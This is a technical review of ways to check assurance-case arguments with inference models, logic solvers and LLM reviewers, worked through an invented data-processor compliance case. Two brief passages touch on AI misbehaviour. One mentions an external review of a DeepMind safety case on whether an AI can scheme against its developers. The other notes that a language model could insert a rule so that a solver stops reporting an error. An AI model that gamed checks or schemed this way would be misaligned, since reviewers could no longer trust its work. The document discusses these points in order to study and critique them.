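| A schedule for deleting personal data | The subject is different |
| An approved procedure for reporting data breaches | The duty is similar but not the same |
| A consultation procedure that begins after processing has started | A legal condition is missing |
| An unapproved draft of the right procedure | The document is relevant but too weak |

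Negative examples drawn from unrelated elements mostly resemble the first row. A model trained on them could accept the unapproved draft because it contains all the expected words. Neither study tested pairs of this kind.

Amaral and colleagues give examples of the second row from real contracts. A sentence about written agreements with other processors had a similarity of 0.52, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the requirement for the controller's written approval, but did not satisfy it. Another sentence satisfied the requirement to identify the controller because it contained the controller's name, but its similarity was only 0.02 because it used none of the requirement's wording.

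For the last two rows, a developer could borrow a technique from Wang and colleagues. When a premise was relevant to a hypothesis but not strong enough to entail or contradict it, they changed the hypothesis slightly so that it was. For R18, the developer could pair the draft procedure first with the claim that a working procedure exists, then with the claim that the processor has drafted a procedure. Only the second claim follows from the draft, but a model that only detects relevance would probably answer "entailment" for both.

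A model trained this way could at least point out evidence that is too weak as described. A person would still have to set the standard of proof, such as how many successful consultations are enough to show that a procedure works.

Until someone tests these harder pairs, the evaluator is better suited to finding irrelevant elements than to approving evidence. Ikhwantri and colleagues suggest using it to remove redundant or irrelevant elements from generated cases.

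### Results with newer models

BERT dates from 2018, and Llama 3.2 1B is very small, so neither study shows what newer models can do. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments on CAE trees with a current model, but recent results exist for other legal texts.

On contracts, a small model trained for the task can still compete with much larger models that were not. Baratov, van Stein and Verberne (2026), in *Breaking Bureaucracy*, tested ten open models on ContractNLI without training them for the task. The best in the main test, Google's Gemma 4 26B, was 81.2% accurate, compared with 86.9% for a fine-tuned BERT. *HARDEN* (2026) reports accuracies of 70.5–72.9% for models with 35 to 397 billion parameters, also not trained for the task, so greater size alone did not help much.

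These scores use the original, looser labels. When Wang and colleagues asked five models to apply the strict definition, accuracy with a plain prompt ranged from 55.9% to 68.4%. The most common error for every model was to call a neutral example an entailment. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in early 2026, did this on 20.3% of all examples and made the opposite error on 2.5%. In an assurance case, a model may therefore silently supply the missing condition that a reviewer is supposed to find.

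The models in Baratov and colleagues' study also detected contradictions poorly, with F1 scores of at most 0.46. Ikhwantri and Marijan combine contradiction and irrelevance under "not entailment", but the difference matters to a firm. An irrelevant document does not support a claim, while a clause that excludes help with consultations would show that C1 is false.

Baratov and colleagues tested whether the probability of the output label was higher for correct answers. It was reliably higher across all labels only for the two smallest Gemma models. For most of the others, high-probability answers needed checking as much as low-probability ones, so a developer could not send only the uncertain pairs to a person.

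Results on statutes are much better. COLIEE, an annual competition in legal information processing, includes yes-or-no questions from the Japanese bar examination. In this task, described in *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* (2026), a system receives the relevant articles of the law and must decide whether they entail a statement. The articles can therefore form a joint premise, as C1 and C2 should in the R18 tree. In 2025, all the entries described in *NOWJ@COLIEE 2025* (2025) were 74% accurate and came sixth. In 2026, the winning system answered 79 of 82 questions correctly (96.3%), although the rules allowed only open models released before mid-July 2025. The questions and teams differed between the two years, so we can't credit the whole increase to better models.

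*Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles...* (Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2026) describes the winning system, which combines votes from several families of models. On an earlier set of 258 questions, it was 93.0% accurate, compared with 84.9% for the best single model. Models from different families made more varied mistakes than one model prompted several times, so their votes could correct one another more often.

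All three of its errors on the 2026 test involved exceptions or quantifiers. In one, every model missed the difference between "all" and "any" and gave the same wrong answer. The same confusion could arise in the R18 tree, because a record of help with one consultation is easy to mistake for evidence about all of them.

Irrelevant text also reduced accuracy. A vote among nine combinations of model and prompt was right on 93.9% of the questions when the models received exactly the relevant articles, but on 86.6% when a search program supplied the articles and included some irrelevant ones. Alshehri and colleagues attribute the fall to the weaker models, which the extra articles confused. To check E1, giving the model the quoted clause and any definitions or exceptions it depends on would therefore be better than giving it the ten nearest passages from a search.

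A developer could use a small inference model to screen every link and a stronger model to examine the doubtful ones. *Privacy Washing* (Brackin, 2026) uses a similar arrangement to look for contradictions in privacy policies, with a panel of three language models as the final check. Brackin notes that inference models trained on everyday text lose accuracy on legal text and often rely on words that the two texts share.

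The risk of screening is that the stronger model never checks what the first filter removes. Brackin's original system discarded pairs of statements that were not similar enough. When a later run kept them, the panel confirmed contradictions among them at a rate of the same order as among the more similar pairs. Including them raised the share of companies with a confirmed contradiction from 13.0% to 20.3% in one collection. In an assurance case, the dangerous filter errors are weak links that the small model marks "entailment", so a developer should also send a random sample of the links with that label to the stronger model or to a person.

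## Checking the argument with formal logic

An inference model can miss the difference between "all" and "any". A solver settles such questions exactly. It is a program that searches for a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If no such situation exists, the conclusion follows. But a solver only accepts claims in a formal language, so a person or a language model has to translate them first. (The predicates that Odu and colleagues wrote for argument patterns look like logic, but they served only as text in a prompt.)

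### Testing a step in the R18 case

Let r stand for any request in which a controller asks the processor for help with consulting the authority before risky processing. Three rules are enough to derive the main claim C0:

1. request(r) → due(r): the contract makes the help due (C1).
2. due(r) ∧ received(r) → helped(r): when staff receive a request for help that is due, they give the help before processing starts (C2).
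3. request(r) → received(r): every request reaches the staff.

C0 then becomes request(r) → helped(r). The solver tests it by assuming all three rules and the negation of C0, which is that some request r₁ brought no help. Rule 1 implies that the help was due, rule 3 that the staff received the request, and rule 2 that they helped. This contradicts the assumption that r₁ brought no help, so C0 follows from the rules.

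The original R18 tree has nothing like rule 3. Without that rule, the solver finds a counterexample:

request(r₁) = true, due(r₁) = true, received(r₁) = false, helped(r₁) = false

In this case, nobody reads the mailbox. Adding rule 3 as a sub-claim repairs the step, but the solver cannot check whether anyone actually reads it.

Chen, Deng and Du (2023), in *Trusta*, describe a desktop program that applies this test to every step of a case. If F₁ to Fₙ are the formulas for the sub-claims and F is the formula for the claim above them, the solver looks for a situation that satisfies

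F₁ ∧ F₂ ∧ … ∧ Fₙ ∧ ¬F

and the step is valid if there is none.

Contradictory sub-claims and circular support are serious faults, but both can pass this test. If C1 puts the time limit at five working days and C2 puts it at thirty, no situation makes both true, so none makes both true and C0 false. The solver would report that C0 follows, and it would report the same for any other claim. A developer should therefore first use the solver to check that the sub-claims can all be true together. Circular support can pass because every claim follows from itself. A program can find a loop in the links, but it won't detect a sub-claim that repeats the main claim in other words unless both have the same formula.

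### The five building blocks

CAE authors use five standard kinds of step, called building blocks. The definitions below follow Stroud's Adelard presentation, *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (2026). The R18 examples are invented.

| Block | What the author does | R18 example |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Divides some aspect of a claim into parts | C0 splits into the contract and the procedure |
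| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object | The procedure works for a new controller because it works for an existing one with the same service |
| Concretion | Defines part of a claim more precisely | "Helps" means answering within five working days |
| Calculation or proof | Computes or proves a value in the claim | An answer takes at most five days because its two steps take at most two and three |
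| Evidence incorporation | Attaches evidence that directly supports a claim | The contract clause E1 supports C1 |

Most of these steps are valid only under a further condition. A decomposition must cover everything that matters, and the two objects in a substitution must be equivalent in the relevant way. In Assurance 2.0, a stricter form of CAE that Bloomfield and Rushby developed, the author is expected to state such conditions as side-claims.

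Trusta's prompt defines all five blocks and gives an example of each, but its substitution example leaves the condition out of the sub-claims. The claim is that a new version of a medical device is safe, and the only sub-claim is that the old version is safe. The equivalence of the two versions appears in the strategy's description. Trusta attaches formulas to claims and evidence but not to strategies, so the solver would reject the step until someone added the equivalence as a premise.

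### Trusta's translations and scores

Trusta uses a language model twice, first to propose sub-claims and then to translate them into formulas. It passes arithmetic to the solver Z3, sets to the solver MONA, and logical relations to a small Prolog interpreter. For example, if processing takes under 1 second and sending takes under 0.5, Z3 confirms that the total is under 2. If sending may take up to 1.5 seconds, Z3 returns a counterexample in which processing takes 0.9 seconds and sending takes 1.4, for a total of 2.3.

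In the 2025 journal version of *Trusta*, Chen, Deng and Du apply the program to a driverless warehouse vehicle that has to stop for obstacles. GPT-4 produced a tree of 36 elements in under two minutes, but it omitted the risk that hard braking would make the goods slide off, so people had to add that branch. No solver would have flagged the omission, since the original claim did not mention goods.

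The solver found a missing condition in the braking argument. Its counterexample was a vehicle with a speed of −2 metres per second, which satisfied the stated limit of "at most 1". Adding the condition that speed is above zero fixed the formula. The problem was more an incomplete translation into logic than a danger in the warehouse, but an engineer could easily overlook such a gap.

Chen and colleagues also list 20 statements from this case that GPT-3.5 translated. They judged that 13 translations had the right logic, but only 8 of those had variable names that the solver could use without changes. In one of the other five, the model wrote "cargo_mass" where related formulas had "mass". A solver treats these as two unrelated quantities, so it may reject a valid step.

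GPT-3.5 did well on concrete statements, such as a friction coefficient above 0.2, and badly on abstract ones. For example, it turned the claim that the vehicle can stop safely into an equation about mass, acceleration and friction. Chen and colleagues recommend using a true-or-false value for such claims. Most claims in a compliance case such as R18 are abstract, so Trusta's arithmetic would help mainly with deadlines.

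The 2023 preprint is better known for comparing generated fragments with human-written ones. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 reproduced 57 fragments from seven fields, including drones, pacemakers and cybersecurity. The average similarity was mostly between 50% and 80%, and Chen and colleagues counted 18 fragments as fully equivalent in meaning. The journal version has the same number of fragments and the same three models, but reports an average similarity of 30–50% and a highest score of 86%.

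The drop probably comes from a change in measurement. For the journal version, the researchers used a commercial similarity service from Baidu. To find out what score a good paraphrase would get, they translated each human-written fragment into Chinese and back. The back-translations should have kept nearly the same meaning, but their scores ranged from 32 to 96. Neither set of percentages is therefore a good measure of whether the generated arguments were sound.

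The journal version adds an experiment with 60 people: safety experts, software developers and graduate students. Half of each group had help from a language model. Chen and colleagues report that Trusta cut the time people needed by more than half, and that students with a model performed almost as well as experts without one. However, participants were rebuilding published fragments while the program showed them a similarity score, and they finished when the score was high enough. Matching a known answer is much easier than writing an argument for a new system.

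### Answer set programming

Another approach translates the whole case into a logic program. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) does this with answer set programming, which can handle exceptions and missing information. The solver, s(CASP), starts from the main claim and works down to the evidence, then prints the justification as a tree. If it cannot prove the claim, the user can query the claim's negation to find out why.

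The method belongs to CLARISSA, a set of tools developed with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA. Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance*, give its rules for each kind of step. A simplified version of R18 might be:

```
c0 :- c1, c2, -d1.
c1 :- e1.
c2 :- e2, e3.
e1.  e2.  e3.
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", a comma means "and", and the last line records that the three items of evidence are present. The defeater D1 is the doubt that requests go to an unread mailbox, and "-d1" means that someone has shown this doubt to be false. If nobody has investigated D1, C0 remains unproved. If a log shows that staff read the mailbox every day, C0 follows. If D1 turns out to be true, C0 loses its support but is not proved false, since the processor might still have helped in some other way.

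These rules also prevent circular support from proving a claim. If the only rule for C2 were "c2 :- c0", then C0 and C2 would depend on each other and the program would prove neither.

So far, each claim is a single symbol, and the program has no information about its content. Varadarajan and colleagues acknowledge that, without defeaters, checking such an argument's validity amounts to checking its structure, namely that everything connects to one main claim and that every branch ends in evidence or an assumption. This adds little to an ordinary check of well-formedness.

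To go further, Murugesan and colleagues record the object, property and environment in each claim. For ArduCopter, an open-source drone system, one claim has the software as its object, "fit for purpose" as its property, and the intended surroundings as its environment. The solver can then apply rules about content:

- **Consistency**: the same object cannot have two conflicting properties, such as "has no vulnerabilities" and "has residual security risks".
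- **Adequacy**: a claim needs certain properties beneath it. The main ArduCopter claim requires the software to meet its intent, be correct and be harmless.
- **Completeness**: every object of a given type must have a given property. In one example, the solver found that the security assessment was not marked as finished.

People have to write these rules. The solver can't detect a conflict between "safe" and "hazardous" unless a rule says they conflict, and an adequacy rule for R18 would require the receipt of requests only if the person writing it had thought of the mailbox. But once written, the rules apply to every later version of the case and to every new draft from a language model. Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from people who write and evaluate cases in aviation and nuclear power, but give no figures for how many faults the solver found or missed.

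### Building a case from its main claim

CLARISSA also includes the Synthesis Assistant, a research tool that Bloomfield presented in 2025. It builds a CAE tree from logical rules, whereas the methods in earlier sections ask a language model to write one. Varadarajan and colleagues list its inputs as a formal main claim, a description of the system, the available evidence, possible defeaters, and a library of "theories". A theory is a reusable argument with its own conditions and known defeaters, and experts can review the theory before anyone applies it.

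One theory applies to the claim that a system meets its requirements and divides those requirements into functional and non-functional ones. The tool then looks for further theories that fit each part, and continues until it reaches the evidence. It can generate every case the rules allow, so the user can choose the cheapest or simplest, and it can point out evidence that no claim uses.

In one demonstration, a software update introduced a library with a known security flaw. An analysis tool detected that the update had broken a security property, and the Synthesis Assistant generated a defeater and attached it to the claim that no longer held.

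Bloomfield hopes that reviewers could concentrate on whether the theories are valid and relevant, because the rest is "knitting". But a gap in a theory, like a gap in an argument pattern, would recur in every case built from it. Bloomfield presents the benefits as hypotheses to test and notes that theories can be hard to understand.

### When the translation is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that the solver checks the formulas, which may not mean what the claims mean. *Formal Assurance Arguments*, a 2015 survey by Graydon, gives an example. Given that a bank is next to a river and that the Desert Bank is a bank, a Prolog program concludes that the Desert Bank is next to a river. The program's logic is valid, but the translator used "bank" for two different things. In R18, the symbol "consultation" could similarly cover a consultation with the supervisory authority and a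 sales meeting with a customer, and a record of the sales meeting would then support C2.

A translator can also write the doubtful step as a rule. If C1 ∧ C2 → C0 is a premise, the solver will accept C0 without rule 3, and the check won't reveal the unread mailbox. A language model trying to make a case pass could easily do this, because adding a rule is the quickest way to remove an error message.

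Bloomfield tested how often translation changes a claim. Google's Gemini Pro converted 285 claims from real safety cases into triples of subject, verb and object, then turned the triples back into English. The result matched the original for 101 claims (35%), preserved the meaning with small differences for 148 (52%), and altered or lost the meaning for 36 (13%). If these errors were independent, about a third of cases with three claims, like R18, would contain at least one such error.

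Most of the losses were qualifications. For example, "internal and external non-nominal conditions" became "non-nominal conditions". A triple for C0 might be (processor, helps, controller), which has no place for "before risky processing". The model also turned headings into claims, so a title about periodic review became a statement that the review is performed. These figures come from one model in early 2025 and a very simple target language, so a newer model with a richer language may do considerably better.

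Translating back into English, as Bloomfield did, is the cheapest safeguard. It reveals missing words well, but it can hide an error in the first translation. Suppose a model defines help before processing like this:

```
helped(R) :- help_date(R, H), start_date(R, S).
```

The rule requires both dates to exist but does not require H to be earlier than S. A model translating the rule back into English might still write "the processor helped before processing started", because the names suggest that order.

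A person who reads the formal claim is more likely to notice the missing comparison, and can also test the rule on an example. If the help came on 10 March and processing began on 1 March, the rule should fail, but here it succeeds. A suitable reader can be hard to find, because a lawyer who understands Article 28 may not read Prolog, and a programmer may not know why "before" matters. CLARISSA helps by keeping the ordinary wording beside the formal version, but the two can stop matching as people edit them.

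The remaining safeguard is to translate less of the argument into logic. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) keeps each claim as a single proposition in ordinary language, which reduces the risk of mistranslation but gives the solver little to check. The three-rule version of R18 exposed the mailbox problem only because it separated sending a request from receiving it. A sensible compromise would be to write detailed formulas for deadlines, quantities and lists of conditions, and keep judgements such as "working procedure" as single propositions for a person to assess.

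Even then, reviewers cannot judge the informal parts without knowing how the formal argument uses them. Graydon points out that a claim about a program's running time may look acceptable on its own but be wrong for an argument in which other tasks can interrupt the program.

### Whether formal checking is worth the effort

Graydon's survey covered 20 papers that proposed some kind of formal assurance argument. Six claimed or implied that mechanical checking would justify more confidence in a case, but none of the 20 offered substantial evidence of a benefit. Rushby was the only author to acknowledge clearly that the benefit was still a hypothesis.

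Graydon also questioned whether the faults that solvers can find are common. One of the papers cited an earlier review that had found 45 fallacies in three real safety arguments. The most common were using the wrong reasons for a claim (16) and misleading or ambiguous language (10). None of the seven kinds of fallacy was strictly formal, so a solver given a faithful translation of the arguments could have missed all 45.

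This is a strong reason not to rely on a solver alone, but translating the argument into logic may be more useful than this implies. Writing R18 as three rules forces the author to ask what connects a request to the staff who should answer it, and a careful author might notice the mailbox before running the solver. Bloomfield likewise suggests that a claim may need attention because it is hard to formalise.

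Work on later tools has not settled the question. Chen and colleagues say that Trusta found subtle problems in more than a dozen industrial projects, but they do not compare the solver with a careful human reviewer. Graydon proposed an experiment that would make this comparison. One group of reviewers would look for every kind of fallacy, while another would leave the formal ones to a program. The researchers would then compare the time each group took and check which formal faults the first group missed. The experiment would be especially worth running on generated cases, because the 45 fallacies came from arguments that people wrote, and language models may make formal errors more often.

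## Using language models as reviewers and to find counter-arguments

A solver can find formal errors, but finding ambiguous wording and weak reasons requires understanding the text. A language model can do this by grading a finished case against a list of criteria or by looking for reasons to doubt it. Researchers have tried both, mostly on human-written cases and with models from 2025 or earlier.

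### Asking for a review

Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models to review GSN cases against one criterion at a time, using the four review stages of the GSN standard as criteria. Each prompt contained the case as structured text, an explanation of GSN, a description of the criterion, and a scale from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (totally incorrect).

The more detailed prompts also fixed the form of the answer. For each problem, the model had to name the element, describe what was wrong and suggest a repair. Under well-formedness it first had to list every label and mark the duplicates, and under criticism and defeat it also had to list defeaters. An invented entry for R18 under criticism and defeat might look like this:

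```
Score: 3
Issue(A1, "The processor has accepted the duty and can carry it out.")
Description(I1, A1, "Nothing shows that controllers' requests
  reach the staff who follow the procedure.")
Suggest(I1, A1, "Add a sub-claim that staff receive every request,
  with the mailbox log as evidence.")
Defeaters(D1, "Requests go to a mailbox that nobody reads.", A1)
```

An author can check this entry in a minute or two because it points to A1. A comment such as "the argument needs more evidence" would fit almost any case. But the suggested repair is riskier than the criticism, because if the developer passes the repair straight back to the generator, the next draft may cite a mailbox log that doesn't exist.

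### Four models and 960 reviews

Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the open model DeepSeek-R1. The four cases had between 24 and 76 elements and covered a lane-management system for cars, the Baidu Apollo component, the infusion pump and the messaging server. The first prompt gave only the criterion, the second added the step-by-step template, and the third also included a worked example, made up of a case for an automated driving system and a human-written review of it. Running every combination five times produced 960 reviews.

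One of the researchers then rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on three qualities. Informativeness is how concretely the review explains its findings, coherence is how free it is from false or invented statements, and usefulness is how much it would help the author of the case. The first three columns below are calculated from the published averages for the prompt with the worked example.

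| Model | Informativeness | Coherence | Usefulness | Overall, worked example | Overall, steps only | Overall, criterion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.24 | 1.93 | 2.68 | 1.95 | 2.02 | 2.92 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.33 | 2.16 | 3.08 | 2.19 | 2.19 | 3.07 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 2.83 | 3.13 | 2.49 | 2.33 | 3.59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.50 | 2.48 | 3.61 | 2.53 | 2.58 | 3.32 |

DeepSeek-R1 came first with every prompt and GPT-4.1 second. The worked example made almost no difference, although Yu and colleagues conclude that the prompt containing it is the best. Across the four models, the overall average was 3.23 with the criterion alone, 2.28 with the steps, and 2.29 with the steps and the example.

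The steps also improved some qualities much more than others. Between the first prompt and the third, average informativeness improved from 3.19 to 1.39 and usefulness from 3.92 to 3.12, but coherence only from 2.56 to 2.35. The template almost guarantees the gain in informativeness because it requires a location, an explanation and a repair for every issue. The reviews became far more specific but only slightly more accurate, which is a concern because a specific false statement is more convincing than a vague one.

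One specific false statement from Gemini was that two goals in the infusion pump case, both labelled G3, lacked support. The first goal is that the pump's developers have dealt with the risk of giving too much of the drug, and it has nothing beneath it. The second concerns giving too little and has a full argument. In the excerpt that Yu and colleagues print, DeepSeek-R1 correctly criticised only the first and suggested adding pump test results.

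The models were most useful for checking well-formedness, where DeepSeek-R1's average score for usefulness reached 1.55 with the steps alone. They usually found at least half of the duplicate labels but not consistently all of them, and they sometimes overlooked elements that the author had marked as undeveloped. Developers need the models least for these checks, because a short program would find every duplicate label and every element marked as undeveloped.

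When assessing expressive sufficiency, the models often flagged supporting documents as vague without having access to them. These comments were useless to an author who had the documents on file. Yu and colleagues suggest letting the model retrieve documents during the review, but they have not yet tested this.

The grades that the models gave the cases are the weakest part of the output. The average grades were all between 2.5 and 3.75, with DeepSeek-R1 generally grading most harshly. Yu and colleagues measured the models' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for several raters, in which 0 is chance agreement. It ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 and was negative for 9 of the 12 combinations of criterion and prompt. These figures are imprecise because there were only four cases, and this kind of kappa usually counts grades of 2 and 3 as the same level of disagreement as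 grades of 1 and 5. Even so, nothing in the results suggests that the grades separate good cases from bad ones, so a firm shouldn't use them to decide whether a case passes.

### What the reviews leave unknown

Nobody had a complete list of the faults in the four cases, so the study can't show what share the models found. A review that reported two real faults and missed a third, fatal one could still have earned a high rating for usefulness. One person made all 960 ratings. A second researcher rated a sample and helped write the guidelines, but the study doesn't report how often the two agreed.

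People wrote all four cases, and generated cases probably contain different errors. They won't have duplicate labels if a program assigns the identifiers, but they are more likely to cite invented documents, which a model can't detect from the text of the case alone. The four models might therefore do better or worse on generated cases than they did here.

A developer could find out by making five copies of a sound R18 tree and planting a different fault in each: a circular link, conflicting time limits, the contract and the procedure swapped, reliance on an unapproved draft, and the word "before" removed. The model's recall is the share of planted faults it reports, and any fault it reports in the unaltered tree is a false alarm.

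Published human reviews provide a more realistic answer key. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a CAE case from Google DeepMind about whether its AI can scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims against its developers' wishes. Two reviewers each took a branch of the case, looked for doubts about every element, and then criticised each other's work. The team found an incomplete main claim, poorly defined terms, missing justifications and unanswered defeaters, among other faults. Researchers could give a model the same case and count how many of these faults it finds, although a recent model may have been trained on the review.

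### Rebutting a claim and undercutting a step

A developer can ask a language model for defeaters only, rather than a general review. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) points out that a traditional case argues only for its main claim and relies on people, who are prone to confirmation bias, to check it. Eliminative argumentation is a notation that includes these defeaters, or doubts, in the argument tree. The case's author then answers each one or records it as a remaining risk.

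The notation distinguishes defeaters by what they attack. The R18 examples are invented.

| Kind | Target | Example for R18 |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A claim | Staff failed to answer the last two requests, so C2 is false |
| Undermining | An item of evidence | An officer wrote the record E3 from memory a year after the consultation |
| Undercutting | The step between claims | Requests go to an unread mailbox, so C0 may be false even if C1 and C2 are true |

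Each kind of defeater needs a different response. If staff do ignore requests, the processor has to change its practice or withdraw the claim. A doubtful record needs better evidence, and the unread mailbox needs another sub-claim. A solver already produces undercutting defeaters when it returns counterexamples to invalid steps, so a language model is most valuable for raising doubts that nobody has expressed in the formulas.

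The labels for objections are easy to mix up. DeepSeek-R1 generated an objection that two goals in the Apollo case rest on the same operational test logs, which might not cover both design and operation. Yu and colleagues call this a rebuttal, but it only questions whether the logs are enough and gives no reason to think that either goal is false.

### Finding the doubts that people found

*Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* proposed using language models to look for defeaters, because engineers may overlook some even when they follow a systematic method. The first experiments tested whether a model knew the notation. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, Khakzad Shahandashti, Sivakumar and colleagues (2023) put 22 questions about eliminative argumentation to GPT-4 Turbo. Two researchers rated the answers 1.40 on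 average, on a scale from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect).

Knowing the notation turned out to be a poor guide to finding good defeaters. In the follow-up, Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues, in *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*, gave the same model nine fragments of real cases. Eight came from the system that protects CERN's particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, from its own beam, and one came from air traffic control. Two raters judged how reasonable the defeaters were, again from 1 (best) to 5:

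| | No system information | System information |
|---|---|---|
| No example | 4.72 | 4.00 |
| One example | 2.94 | 3.89 |

A single example helped most when the prompt contained no system information. Adding that information to the example made the ratings worse, though Odu and colleagues later found the opposite when they filled argument patterns. The fragments contain only about 20 human-written defeaters in total, so the difference may not mean much.

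Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024), in *CoDefeater*, report much better results with an older model, GPT-3.5. They also used the CERN case, with 61 claims and 103 human-written defeaters, and added a small case of their own about a drone's battery, with 6 claims and 20 defeaters. They told the model to act as an expert safety analyst and find all the unique defeaters, giving it one claim at a time and no other information about either system. Two researchers compared its answers with the human-written defeaters. More than half of these had a complete match, more than a third had a partial match, and 17 had none.

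The two studies measured different things, which probably explains most of the gap. Gohar and colleagues counted how many human-written defeaters the model reproduced and did not count its extra suggestions as mistakes, while Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues rated the suggestions themselves. Under the first method, a model that lists twenty doubts about every claim will match most of the human-written ones, even if its other suggestions are useless.

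In the 17 misses, GPT-3.5 had particular trouble with defeaters that question a claim's assumptions. One CERN claim concerns what happens when a protection circuit loses its 10 MHz signal. The human analysts asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, since another signal of similar frequency might mislead the circuit. GPT-3.5 listed ways the signal could be lost but did not question the choice of signal. In the R18 case, the comparable mistake would be to list ways staff might mishandle a request without asking whether requests reach them.

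The model also produced doubts that the analysts had missed. When Gohar and colleagues asked it for more doubts about the drone battery, they judged five of the new ones feasible. In one, the drone drains its battery by dodging repeated interference, such as attacks by birds, which happen quite often to real drones. Other suggestions were redundant or far-fetched, such as doubts about budget constraints.

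### How many generated doubts are worth having

Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, showed their 171 generated defeaters to the developers of the two cases. One case was for the CERN system and the other was for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The developers confirmed 25% of the defeaters as reasonable doubts or real errors.

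That is about 43 defeaters, a respectable result for two industrial cases that engineers had already examined. But someone also had to consider the other 128, which would take nearly 11 hours if dismissing each one took five minutes. Some of the 128 may also have been valid, since the people who build a case are the most likely to defend it.

*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025), a later presentation of the project, reports that about 52% of the defeaters gave concrete information about what was wrong, where and why. Only about 5% contained a hallucination that nobody could repair. Eight practitioners also used the tool while developing cases, and they added about 32% of its defeaters to their arguments. Of the defeaters identified in that trial, about 30% came only from the model and 23% only from the people. This is the best evidence that a model adds something, and equally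 good evidence against using it alone. The practitioners found the tool most useful as a check after they had made a first pass themselves.

Viger argues that using language models to find defeaters is fairly safe because a hallucinated defeater creates false doubt, which wastes some of the engineer's time but doesn't lead them to approve a dangerous system. This is true of any single defeater, but a long list can still create false confidence. An engineer who has answered forty generated doubts may feel that the search is complete, even if the model missed the one that matters because it made the same assumption as the engineer.

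Graydon and Lehman point out that some studies criticise a model for producing the wrong number of defeaters, although there is no correct number. Their larger objection is that many published examples are ordinary failure conditions, such as a loss of power, which engineers already search for in a safety analysis. Nobody has shown whether generating defeaters adds to that analysis, replaces it or repeats it. For R18, "the server with the procedure is down" is a failure condition, whereas "the request log covers only requests from the web form" is a doubt about the argument that an ordinary analysis of failures could easily miss.

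### How far experts agree

Judging a defeater is difficult for people too. In the data from Viger and colleagues, two reviewers gave each part of a defeater 0 if it was missing or unacceptable, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, calculated how well the two agreed, using Cohen's kappa:

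κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of defeaters on which the reviewers agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. When rating the reasons in the cruise-control defeaters, the reviewers agreed in 42 of 75 cases, so p_o is 0.56. Both gave most reasons a 2, so p_e is 0.57 and kappa is −0.02.

| Case | What is wrong | Where | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 0.38 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
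| CERN | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

Kappa tends to be low when both reviewers give nearly everything the same high mark, so these figures somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. But the reviewers gave different marks to about 40% of the reasons.

Agreement was higher in the other studies, at 0.54 for the reasonableness ratings of GPT-4 Turbo and 0.81 in *CoDefeater*. The task in *CoDefeater* was easier, because deciding whether two sentences express the same doubt requires less judgement than deciding whether the doubt is a good one. Gohar and colleagues also seem to have calculated the 0.81 after the reviewers met to discuss their ratings.

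A firm that wants to compare two models on defeaters should therefore first have at least two people rate the same sample. If the raters agree as little as the reviewers did on "why", the firm can't conclude anything from a small difference between the models.

### Scoring defeaters automatically

Rohlinger and colleagues hoped to replace these uncertain judgements with a program. They converted each defeater into a vector with BERT and trained simple classifiers to predict its rating. Some classifiers also received information about the assurance case, such as how similar the defeater was to the element it attacked. They trained the classifiers mainly on defeaters the reviewers had agreed on, then tested them on 42 cruise-control and 50 CERN defeaters, most of which had at least one differing rating.

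Rohlinger and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.84 for a "general match" with both reviewers, which appears to count a prediction as correct if either reviewer gave that rating. The reviewers often disagreed, which makes this a very easy test. If one gave a 1 and the other a 2, both answers are right. The published distributions and kappa values imply that a program that always answered 2 would match at least one reviewer on 40 of the 42 cruise-control reasons. The classifier that Rohlinger and colleagues prefer gave a 2 to 40 of the 42. Its F1 scores against each reviewer separately ranged from 0.43 to 0.69.

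They also say that the classifier improved agreement by about 40%. The two reviewers had a kappa of −0.50 on the cruise-control reasons in the test set, while the classifier's kappa was −0.09 with one and 0.10 with the other. But the reviewers' kappa is so low because the test set consists of defeaters they disagreed about. Choosing labels by coin toss would give a kappa near zero with both reviewers, which is much the same improvement.

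Even a perfect version of this classifier would predict only whether a defeater is specific and reasonable on paper, not whether it is true. "Staff never test the consultation procedure" could get full marks even if the processor tests the procedure every month, and someone would have to ask the processor to find out.

### Checklists and defeater cards

A developer can give the search more structure by telling the model or the engineer what kinds of doubt to look for. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, sorted the defeaters in six published safety arguments into seven categories. All six arguments concern physical systems, but the categories transfer quite well to the invented R18 case:

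| Category | Example for R18 |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | The procedure worked once, so the author concludes that it always works |
| Context | A request arrives while the only trained officer is on leave |
| Evidence validity | The consultation record predates the current procedure |
| Requirements | The main claim leaves out the word "before" |
| Structure | Every request depends on one mailbox with no backup |
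| Adversarial action | A manager hides a request to avoid delaying a sale |
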